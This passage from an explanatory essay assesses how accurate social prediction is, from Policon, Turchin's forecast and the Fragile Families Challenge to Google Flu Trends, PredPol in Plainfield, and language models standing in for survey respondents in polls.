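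Feder found that Policon's forecasts were more specific than analysts' and hit what he called the bull's eye twice as often. An analyst who says a government will probably cut a subsidy may be right, but a forecast of a 50 percent cut is more useful. Some of this advantage may come from making experts list every participant and state their assumptions, with the bargaining calculations adding little. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's forecasts with a simple average of the same numbers. *The European Union Decides* (2006), a large study of European Union decisions, tested several bargaining models this way and found that a weighted average of the participants' positions was at least as accurate as most of the more elaborate models.

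Bueno de Mesquita has made many of his forecasts for governments and companies, which have usually kept them confidential. Outsiders therefore can't count the misses or tell how many of the successes were on questions any well-informed person would have answered correctly.

### Turchin and the year 2020

In February 2010 the ecologist Peter Turchin warned in a letter to *Nature* that instability was likely to grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He pointed to stagnating wages, inequality, public debt and a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees. He also noted that American violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020.

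Turchin drew on a theory that Jack Goldstone, later of the Task Force, had developed to explain revolutions. In Turchin's version, political stress is the product of three pressures: hardship among ordinary people, competition among the elite for too few positions, and weak government finances. Because the pressures are multiplied, a 50% increase in each makes political stress about 3.4 times as large (1.5³). But the result depends on how the researcher measures each pressure, and there are few historical cases for checking that choice.

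Huge protests, some violent, followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. In a warning published a decade earlier, Turchin had correctly predicted that unrest would increase and approximately when.

Turchin's letter, however, gave no probability, did not specify a kind of event and set no level of violence below which the forecast would have failed. A wave of strikes, a run of assassinations or a rise in riots in any of several years could have fitted it. In 2012 he published a count of American political violence since 1780, which later readers could use as a measure. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev reported that demonstrations and riots had increased in the United States and several European countries, as he had forecast. They had no set of similar forecasts for other decades and countries, so they could not show how often the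 theory raises false alarms.

The 50-year cycle is the weakest part of the forecast. Three peaks give only two intervals, and Turchin's own data have no peak around 1820.

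## Predicting individual lives and crowds from records and online traces

Researchers who try to predict individual lives can learn from the histories of thousands of survey respondents or millions of taxpayers, whereas forecasters of war have only a few new wars a year to learn from. They usually use supervised learning, in which a program looks for a rule that links past records to known outcomes. The researchers then test the rule on people whose data they held back from the program.

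Suppose she wants to use teachers' reports at age 9 to predict school grades at age 15, on a scale from 1 to 4. In her training data, children with good reports later averaged 3.2 and children with poor reports 2.6. The two groups are the same size, so the overall average is 2.9. Her rule predicts 3.2 after a good report and 2.6 after a poor one. She tests it on four children she left out of the training data.

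| Child | Report at 9 | Rule's prediction | Overall average | Actual grade |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Good | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| B | Good | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| C | Poor | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| D | Poor | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The usual measure, R², is a skill score that uses squared errors and takes the training average as its benchmark:

$$R^2=1-\frac{0.25+0.36+0.25+0.25}{0.64+0.09+0.04+0.64}=0.21$$

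This is a small improvement. The typical miss (RMSE) falls only from 0.59 points to 0.53.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of this method on individual lives used a survey of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers, visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary. Social scientists had used the data in more than 750 journal articles.

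In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) turned the survey into a prediction contest before anyone outside the study had seen the results from age 15. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

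In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid predictions. They could check their scores on some of the held-back families during the contest, but the organisers kept the rest for the final test. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes.

The organisers also tried a benchmark with just four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this benchmark, and many were less accurate.

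The R² of 0.05 for eviction represents only a small gain in accuracy because eviction is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that only 6 percent of families in the training data had faced eviction. Predicting a 6 percent chance for every family would give a Brier score of about 0.056, and an R² of 0.05 would lower that to 0.054. The models made their largest errors on the families who did face eviction, the ones a housing agency would most want to find.

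Combining the entries barely helped, although combinations have worked well for polls and epidemics. The teams used very different methods, but even the two least similar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

A larger study using the same survey suggests that the six outcomes were not an unlucky choice. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than predicting the average. The median gain in R² over a rule that used only the most useful variable was 0.01.

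A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Even here the elaborate methods added little. For height, the child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33, and adding height at age 9 raised it to 0.62, matching the full procedure. Outcomes about parents were easier to predict than outcomes about teenagers, with a median R² of 0.11 compared with 0.02.

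These results cover one survey and a gap of six years, while social services often predict only weeks or months ahead. But the contest was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the training and test families had children of the same age. A welfare agency has to learn from earlier children, and the patterns may have changed since. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites other studies in which simple rules also competed with complex models, using a single variable or information about a person's neighbourhood or school district.

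### What the models missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the survey to find out why the predictions of grades had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades had been far above or below what the contest's best model had predicted. Each family's main interviewer did not know whether the prediction had been too high or too low.

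They divided the error into two parts. If $X$ is a child's record at age 9, $Y$ the later grade and $\hat f(X)$ the prediction, then

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

The first part, irreducible error, is how much grades vary among children with identical records. In the small example, A and B both had good reports, so no rule based on reports could be right about both. The second part, learning error, is how far the prediction is from the true average grade of children with that record.

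The interviews suggested several reasons why children with similar records had such different grades. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but after age 9 her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and later dropped out. Other families described smaller events, or circumstances that the survey had measured badly or not at all.

| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the family described |
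|---|---:|---:|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, grandparents and an aunt helped at crucial times |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her conflict with her mother was far worse than the survey's lowest answer, "not very close" |

These accounts are plausible, but they can't show how much of the total error each cause produced. Many bereaved children keep their grades up, and families who know how things turned out may give too much weight to a memorable event. Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

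Asking more questions can make predictions worse. Fewer children then share the same record, which reduces irreducible error, but the program has more to learn, which can increase learning error. If an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed each pair to interact, the program would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 children. Adding families would reduce the learning error but would not help the program predict the death of Bella's father.

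### Whole countries as training data

National registers can supply those extra families. In Denmark and the Netherlands, government records cover whole populations, often for decades, and include the dates of events such as house moves and job changes. If small samples caused the poor results in the Fragile Families Challenge, registers should produce better results.

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a transformer (the type of network used in language models) trained on Danish registers. It represents a person's life as a sequence of events, such as a pay rise or a heart attack, much as a text is a sequence of words, and uses that sequence to predict early death and aspects of personality. According to *ASCENDgpt* (2025), the registers covered more than six million people, and life2vec scored 0.41 for early death on a scale where 0 is no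 better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Life2vec predicted deaths within four years and had access to health records. Predicting a whole lifespan from basic social facts is much harder. The best method in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* had an R² of 0.013. For most people, it predicted death between the ages of 76 and 82, so it barely distinguished those who died young from those who reached old age.

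The Dutch contest PreFer directly compared registers with a survey. Its plan, *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data in a Data Challenge to Predict Fertility* (2024), listed small samples as one suspected reason for the American results. Participants used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. The survey had 987 people with known outcomes for training and 395 for testing. The registers covered almost six million people, about four million of them in the training data.

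Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, reported the results from 147 participants. Their main measure was the F1 score. If $P$ is the share of predicted parents who did have a child, and $R$ is the share of actual parents whom the model found, then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and a perfect model scores 1. The best register model found 64 percent of the new parents, and 55 percent of the people it picked had a child, which gives 0.59.

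| Data | Method | F1 score |
|---|---|---:|
| Survey | Best entry (a combination of decision trees) | 0.76 |
| Survey | Stated plans to have a child | 0.64 |
| Survey | A few demographic facts | 0.25 |
| Registers | Best entry (a combination of decision trees) | 0.59 |
| Registers | A transformer based on life2vec | 0.57 |
| Registers | A language model adapted to life histories | 0.57 |
| Registers | A few demographic facts | 0.19 |

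The demographic benchmarks look weaker than they are. They classified someone as a future parent only if the estimated chance was above 50 percent, a high threshold when just 15 percent of people in the registers had a child. Several teams had instead chosen the cut-off that gave them the best F1 score.

Asking people whether and when they planned to have a child was a much stronger benchmark, and only 38 percent of the survey entries beat it. The registers contained no such question, which largely explains why a survey of about a thousand people produced better predictions than the records of four million. The survey also had a higher proportion of new parents, which makes a high F1 score easier to get. After Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey's lead shrank, with F1 scores of 0.63 for the survey and 0.59 for the registers. When they tested both models on the same people,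 the survey model still had smaller errors.

The best register model's score fell to 0.50 when it was trained on only as many cases as the survey had, but adding more people beyond about 100,000 made little difference. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available. Registers therefore seem most useful as a supplement to asking people about their plans.

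### Missing data, weak methods or chance

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well anyone could have done. They simulated a population in which only age, having a partner and wanting a child affected births, apart from luck. Couples who wanted a child started trying at once, but the month of conception was random, some pregnancies failed, and some couples who didn't want a child had one because their contraception failed. For a population like the survey's, a model given all three facts about everyone scored 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1 percent of births and 0.86 if it caused 17 percent, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.

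The best survey entry scored 0.76, so biological luck accounts for only part of its error. The rest could come from missing information, weak methods or kinds of luck that the simulation left out, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. Weak methods seem the least likely main cause, because very different programs got similar scores and tended to miss the same people. The top five register models all missed the same 21 percent of new parents. Weak methods could still be the main cause, though, since the teams had limited computing power and the programs might all have failed to use the same information.

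*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) addressed the same question for crowds, using chains of reposts on Twitter. Even the best models explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread. The researchers then simulated posts spreading through a network like Twitter's, where they could control how appealing each post was. Very accurate prediction was possible only if the posts were all alike and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Small differences between posts, or small errors in judging their appeal, sharply reduced the best possible accuracy.

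Martin and colleagues concluded that the realistic limit on accuracy was close to what they had already reached. Their simulation makes this plausible but can't prove it, because the simulated limit depends on the rule they chose for how posts spread.

When missing data limits the accuracy of predictions, better data can improve them. In 2025 *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reported the finding in its title, using short essays by British people born in 1958. Writing a good essay is partly a test of ability, so the model was to some extent measuring cognition rather than forecasting it. The results also come from a single generation in one country.

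Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, adapted a large language model to life histories from long-running surveys. They hope that what the model learned about human lives from ordinary text will make up for the small number of people in such surveys. This should help most when training data are scarce. PreFer's language model, which had data on four million people to learn from, did no better than the decision trees.

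### Searching for flu

Companies also hold records that people did not create for research. Facebook "likes" contained clues to personality, and Google thought its search records could reveal flu outbreaks. US health officials published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but only after a delay of one or two weeks. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, estimated the current share from searches.

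Google's engineers counted how often people had used each of 50 million common search terms every week. They tested each term separately to see how well it tracked the official figures in nine regions. Then they combined the highest-scoring terms and found that a set of 45 worked best on data they had held back. If $Q$ is the share of all searches that used these terms and $I$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model was

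$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I}=\alpha\,\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}+\varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is a number estimated from past data and $\varepsilon$ is the error. In 42 later weeks that the engineers had kept aside, the average correlation with the official figures was 0.97.

The hundred best terms included some about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. The engineers left these out, but with 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points, other terms could have matched the flu data by chance or because people used them in winter.

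Swine flu arrived in spring 2009, outside the normal flu season. Cook, Conrad and colleagues found in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011) that the model's correlation with the official figures fell to 0.29 in the first wave. Almost half of the searches it counted concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people made fewer of these searches than expected. In the second wave the correlation recovered to 0.92, but the typical error was almost four times its pre-pandemic level.

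Google built a new model with about 160 terms. Its correlation of 0.95 for the first wave was a hindcast, because the engineers had trained the model on data from that wave. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in early 2013 they were more than double the official figure.

A simple formula based on the time of year and the official figures from earlier weeks did better. Google's estimates had a skill of −0.56 against this benchmark. The searches still contained useful information. A formula that combined them with the official figures and corrected for Google's recent errors had a skill of 0.25.

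Changes to Google's search service are a more likely cause of the overestimates than news reports about flu, which may have caused some of the extra searches but can't easily explain two years of overestimates. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could prompt healthy people to look up flu. Outsiders could not test this fully because Google never published the complete list of search terms.

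Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) identified these problems but stressed that not every project using such data suffers from them. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015.

### Counting tweets before elections

In 2010 a team in Munich reported that German parties' shares of about 100,000 tweets before the 2009 election came within an average of 1.65 percentage points of their shares of the vote. The team had counted only the parties already in parliament. When other researchers repeated the count with the Pirate Party included, it had the most tweets, although it had won only 2 percent of the vote.

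The Spanish computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello tried to predict the 2008 US presidential election from tweets, and his method put Barack Obama ahead even in Texas, which he lost by about 12 points. In 2012 Gayo-Avello reviewed the research and found that almost all the published "predictions" had appeared after the elections. By then a researcher could choose the dates, parties and counting method that best matched the result.

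He also objected that researchers compared their results with coin tosses. In US congressional races, a better benchmark is to predict that the incumbent will win, which is usually right about nine times in ten. Twitter users were younger than voters in general, and a few enthusiasts wrote many of the political tweets. Pollsters who know their respondents' ages can correct for such a difference, but most tweets don't include the writer's age. Campaigns could also post more if they knew their tweets were being counted.

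### Predicting crime in Plainfield

PredPol, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, sold software to police that used past crime reports to predict where and when crimes would happen. Each prediction gave a type of crime, a police shift of almost 12 hours and a square about 500 feet across. The company said patrols in these squares would deter crime, which makes the forecasts hard to test, as with Simulmatics's riot prediction in Rochester.

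Data from Plainfield, New Jersey, made it possible to avoid this problem because the police there had bought the software but hardly used it. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) compared predictions for February to December 2018 with the city's crime reports, excluding the 129 predictions for places that officers had visited during the shift.

| Type of crime | Predictions | Predictions that matched a report | Reported crimes | Crimes that matched a prediction |
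|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The success rate of under 0.5 percent understates the software's accuracy, because it made 80 predictions a day in a city with about one reported crime a day of the relevant types. If every crime had matched exactly one prediction, the rate would still have been only 1.4 percent. The 10 percent of crimes that the software anticipated is a fairer measure, but an officer would have had to visit hundreds of squares for each of those crimes.

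The Markup judged Geolitica's software slightly better than throwing darts at a map. A more useful benchmark would be a map of last year's crimes, since crime tends to recur in the same places. In Seattle, half of the reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of the blocks. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When her department complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

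Geolitica did not reply to The Markup's findings. It was about to close, and SoundThinking, which had hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) also quotes a Plainfield sergeant who had praised the software on Geolitica's website for predicting a robbery to within ten feet. A captain in the same department said he didn't know of the incident and doubted the software had helped.

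Both the software and the test relied on reported crime, which is only part of all crime. A US government survey published in 2019 found that 41 percent of victims of violent crime had reported it. Some of the apparent false alarms in Plainfield may therefore have been correct predictions of crimes that nobody reported. If unreported crimes matched the predictions as often as reported ones did, counting them would raise the overall success rate to about 1 percent.

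Differences in how often victims report crimes can also send police to the wrong places. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 crimes, but victims report 50 in one and 40 in the other. A program trained on the reports will send more patrols to the first. If the extra officers record more offences there, the next round of predictions will send even more. An earlier investigation by The Markup found that Geolitica's software had disproportionately sent officers to poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 places. Black, Latino and poorer victims are more likely than others to report crimes, which could account for some of that pattern.

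Crime data can be useful without predicting which shift will have a robbery. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis of crime reports and land-use data showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide where to build first, and community groups turned some of the city's lots into well-lit green spaces.

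## Language models standing in for survey respondents

In the Dutch birth contest, asking people whether they planned to have a child was more useful than government records on millions of people. But representative samples for surveys are getting harder to find, which Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) describe as one of the most pressing problems in public opinion research. Some researchers and firms now put survey questions to language models instead, which takes minutes and costs far less than interviewing people.

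### From a profile to a poll

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a person with a given profile. A researcher might describe a 46-year-old white woman in Ohio who left school at 18, leans Republican and voted for Donald Trump in 2024, then ask the model which party's Senate candidate she will support.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose that, for one voter's profile, it gives "Republican" 56 percent and "Democrat" 24 percent, with the rest spread over other words. The researcher keeps the two valid answers and rescales them to add up to 100 percent, so the voter's predicted chance of voting Democratic is 24/80 = 30 percent. Other researchers have the model write one answer per profile and count the answers as in an ordinary poll.

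The last step is post-stratification, much as Simulmatics weighted its voter types. If profile $i$ stands for a share $w_i$ of adults, has a probability $v_i$ of voting and a probability $p_i$ of choosing the Democrat, then the Democrat's share of the vote is

$$D=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,v_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i\,v_i}$$

Here is an invented state with three profiles.

| Profile | Share of adults | Chance of voting | Chance of choosing the Democrat |
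|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retired Republican | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| Middle-aged Democrat | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| Young independent | 25% | 30% | 60% |

The Democrat gets 45.9 percent and loses by 8.2 points. A model can get the first two rows right using little more than the party labels, but it can get the third badly wrong. If 75 percent of the young independents who vote would actually choose the Democrat, she loses by only 4.7 points.

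### The first studies

Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*. They described thousands of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, to OpenAI's early model GPT-3, and had it predict how each person had voted in 2012, 2016 or 2020. The predictions matched about 90 percent of the real votes, according to a summary in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

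This is less impressive than it sounds, because the profiles included each person's party. More than nine in ten Americans who identify with a party usually vote for its presidential candidate, so guessing that everyone votes for their own party would also get most answers right.

Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers to Pew Research Center questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Many groups' opinions differed widely from the models' answers, even when the prompt told the model which group to represent. Verasight summarizes this research as showing that the method works much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others.

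Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer as real survey participants and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to the human ones, but its ratings varied far less from person to person. Almost half of the estimated relationships between people's traits and their ratings differed significantly from those in the human data. The same prompt also gave different results over three months, so a pollster using a synthetic survey could easily mistake a software update for a shift in public opinion.

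### Training-data leakage

A language model's training data may include the results of the survey it is supposed to predict, or news reports about them. This training-data leakage can make the model look skilled when it is partly repeating those results.

Argyle's study shows a possible sign of leakage. OpenAI had collected GPT-3's training text by 2019, so only the last of the study's three elections took place after the text ended. The model's estimate of the Republican candidate's support among the survey's participants was off by 1.3 percentage points for 2012, 4.5 for 2016 and 6.0 for 2020. Three elections are too few to prove that leakage caused the pattern, and human pollsters also had difficulty with 2016 and 2020.

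Verasight, a polling company, has compared answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions. Its first test used 1,500 real people and 1,500 synthetic respondents with the same traits. Morris reported in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* that the average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were less accurate than the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini.

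Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports errors of about two points on questions pollsters ask constantly and up to 12.8 points on newer ones. One new question asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. The model's synthetic respondents favored the option that was less popular among real respondents, and almost none of them answered "don't know".

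Leakage may not fully explain this gap. Pollsters constantly ask about presidential approval, which party predicts well. Party predicts opinions on zoning much less well, so a model trained without any polls might also be less accurate on zoning. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a customer, because anyone who needs the answer to a much-polled question can look it up.

Giving the model more information did not solve the problem. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes tests in which GPT-5 reasoned step by step and received each person's voting record and one of their political attitudes. Accuracy sometimes fell, and one estimate of opinion on immigration was 11.3 points off. In December 2025 the company invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which it put to 2,000 adults. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*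 reports that synthetic respondents failed to reproduce people's answers to either the political or the non-political questions. Some options that real people chose hardly appeared among the synthetic answers.

Researchers can try to avoid leakage by using only surveys newer than a model's training text, but companies often update their models and are vague about training cutoff dates. Only a forecast made before the results exist can rule out leakage of those results. The model may still have had access to early polls of the same race, but so may any other forecaster.

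### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight made such a forecast for 14 competitive Senate races in 2026. The three researchers, including Morris, began with a table that divided the population by place and personal traits into 21 million cells, where Simulmatics had used 480 voter types. They adjusted the table to match the results of the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 figures for how many Americans identify with each party. Then they drew 1,000 profiles for each state and had GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimate how likely each was to vote for each candidate.

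The team finalized its forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with polling averages from the same day. The errors are in percentage points of a candidate's lead.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typical error (RMSE) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average error in favour of Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The synthetic forecasts had a skill of 1 − 8.3/6.4 = −0.30 relative to the polls, meaning they were less accurate. The number of correctly predicted winners is weaker evidence because the two methods differed by only one race.

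The errors have two parts, a lean shared by all the states and a scatter around that lean:

$$\text{RMSE}^2=\text{lean}^2+\text{scatter}^2$$

The scatter was therefore about 6.0 points for the synthetic respondents and 5.1 for the polls. Most of the gap in accuracy came from the larger Republican lean. The team could subtract that lean from future forecasts only if it stayed the same.

Some of the scatter may have come from the choice of profiles. If the 1,000 profiles were a simple random draw and most belonged to committed partisans, chance could have moved a state's lead by nearly three points. A much larger draw would remove this error at little cost, but it would not change the lean and would lower the overall error only from 8.3 to about 7.8. Adding synthetic respondents beyond a few thousand improves a forecast very little.

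Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if synthetic ones do badly. After the election, it advertised that national polls using its data had come within about two points of the House vote, while polling averages had missed by more than four. The researchers settled their forecasts beforehand, so they couldn't choose a bad version afterwards, but they designed the system they were testing. A firm that sells synthetic polls might have built a better one.

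The results were also preliminary, taken from The New York Times two days after the election. This probably matters little for the comparison, because if later counting moved every race one point towards the Democrats, the typical errors would rise to about 9.0 and 7.0 points, and the polls would still be about two points more accurate.

A more important limitation is that the 14 races took place on the same day and shared much of their error. Stevenson found that in the final Senate polls of five national firms, every miss of more than five points understated the Democrats. In a year when polls overstated the Democrats, synthetic respondents with a Republican lean might have been more accurate than the polls.

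The researchers also compared their synthetic voters with the real voters in CNN's survey, group by group. The differences between the synthetic groups correlated with the real differences at 0.79 but were too small. The errors were largest for young voters, independents who leaned to neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. Such people's votes are hard to predict from a profile, and Pool's team had much the same difficulty with its cross-pressured voters in 1960.

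Even so, an American election should be an easy subject for a language model, because voting is closely tied to party and the training text contains an enormous amount about both.

### Simulating the House vote

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave synthetic respondents much more information. The team, from the University of Amsterdam and Oxford, drew on research into how people answer survey questions, according to which a person has to understand the question, recall relevant facts, form a judgement and fit it to the available answers.

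Jonaitis and colleagues gave each synthetic voter a biography and memories of major events, and gave some of them news to read. The model then predicted, in a series of steps, whether each voter would vote and for whom. The team did this for one week of the 2026 House campaign and used multilevel regression with post-stratification to estimate the vote nationally and in each district.

The synthetic public gave Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Profiles with only demographic traits produced a smaller Democratic lead. Simulated voters who read the news were more Democratic than those who relied on memory, although the uncertainty was large. The team thought the extra detail had moved the estimate in the right direction but too far, and described a persistent leftward bias.

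The simulation looks more accurate than the polls when both are compared with the election result. If Morris's projection of a 14-point Democratic lead is right, the simulation was 4.7 points too high and the polls were 5.3 points too low. If the final lead is below 13.7 points, just 0.3 points less than projected, the polls will have been closer.

A single national figure can't show that the simulation was as good as the polls, because errors of similar size could be a coincidence. A model with a constant lean towards Democrats will also look most accurate in years when they do unexpectedly well. The district estimates would be a better test, because they show whether the synthetic voters captured the differences between places. The average of the two figures, 13.7, would have been almost exactly right, but nobody had a reason before the vote to weight them equally.

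Verasight's synthetic voters were too Republican and the House simulation's were too Democratic, although both represented the same electorate in the same campaign. Language models therefore don't have a single political lean that a pollster could subtract. The lean depends on the model, the profiles, the news and the prompt, and an ordinary survey has no election result to measure it against.

### Exaggerated and compressed differences

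In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins, synthetic respondents it had built from detailed data about real people, comparing their answers with its surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Pew also examined factual knowledge, the effect of changing the AI model, and questions about current events. Current events are a natural weak point because a model whose training text ended months ago can only predict people's reactions from their general outlook.

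Pew found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost unanimous (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). In Verasight's Senate test, by contrast, the differences between groups were too small.

The way researchers collect the answers could produce either error. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a policy. Because a model's information about the groups is imprecise, it gives each member of the first group a 56 percent chance of supporting it and each member of the second a 44 percent chance.

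| | Real support | Average of the probabilities | Likeliest answer for each person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First group | 60% | 56% | 100% |
| Second group | 40% | 44% | 0% |
| Difference | 20 points | 12 points | 100 points |

Averaging the probabilities, as Verasight did, makes the groups look too similar. Taking the most likely answer for each person makes them look like opposites, with everyone in a group agreeing. A researcher could instead draw each answer at random according to the probabilities, which would bring the difference back to about 12 points. A language model that writes one answer per person doesn't always match those probabilities, because it often repeats the same likely answer.

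The two tests also covered different topics. Groups of Americans vote very differently from one another, which leaves a model less room to exaggerate the differences. On many other questions their opinions are close, so a model that relies on stereotypes will produce differences that don't exist. Verasight's zoning question fits this account, because the synthetic respondents exaggerated the support for both sides.

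Another possible cause is that Verasight had adjusted its profiles to match the 2024 election. If young people moved further towards the Democrats in 2026 than older people did, a model that stayed close to the 2024 pattern would have underestimated the gap between the two groups. Reading the probabilities differently would not fix this, because the model would have failed to detect the change.

So the two findings don't contradict each other, though it isn't clear how much each cause contributed. Researchers could find out by using the same questions and profiles and collecting the answers both ways.

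Even if language models got the differences between groups right, that would not be enough for many uses. Political scientists also study which opinions go together, such as whether people who want lower taxes also want less immigration. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with a large 2024 survey on 52 attitudes and found that the models did not reproduce these connections properly. Cerina also worked on the House simulation.

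### Firms that sell synthetic polls

The best-known seller of simulated survey respondents is Aaru, a New York start-up founded in 2024 that simulates populations with AI agents. It attracted attention that June by correctly predicting the winner of a Democratic congressional primary in New York. In November, its simulation of the presidential election put Kamala Harris narrowly ahead of Donald Trump, who won.

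Two contests are weak evidence either way. To judge whether Aaru can replace polls, a customer would need the firm's advance forecasts for many contests, including the size of each predicted lead, and polls from the same dates.

Aaru and the accountancy firm EY also recreated a survey of wealthy investors, and reported a median correlation of about 0.9 between simulated and real answers. As with Simulmatics's correlation, this doesn't show how large the errors were. Investors' opinions also change slowly, and earlier surveys were available, so last year's results would be a sensible benchmark.

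The published results of synthetic polls can mislead readers. *AI polls are fake polls*, on Nate Silver's website, describes an Axios story which reported that a majority of people trusted their own doctors and nurses. The story didn't mention that these "people" were Aaru's language models. The article also says that the large survey companies Qualtrics and Ipsos are developing synthetic panels.

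Another organisation, the Public Sentiment Institute, added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people. Treating all 487 as ordinary respondents would reduce the margin of error from about 5.1 points to 4.4, but the agents are not members of the public. They make up 23 percent of the sample, so if their answers are ten points off, they move the result by 2.3 points, while the smaller margin of error makes the poll look more precise. Even the co-founder of Electric Twin, a synthetic-respondent company, thought the practice hard to defend.

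Much of the published criticism comes from organisations whose work is interviewing people. Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not create synthetic public opinion, and the survey organisation NORC argues for real respondents in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. These organisations' interest in human surveys is a reason to want tests by others, but sellers of synthetic respondents have the opposite interest and could answer the criticism by publishing sealed forecasts.

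### Pretesting and combined samples

Synthetic respondents are most useful where a mistake does little harm. A researcher can try out a draft questionnaire on them before paying for interviews, and may notice that a question is ambiguous or that an answer option is missing. Real people still answer the final version. The researcher shouldn't delete an option just because no synthetic respondent chose it, since Verasight's tests show that real people might.

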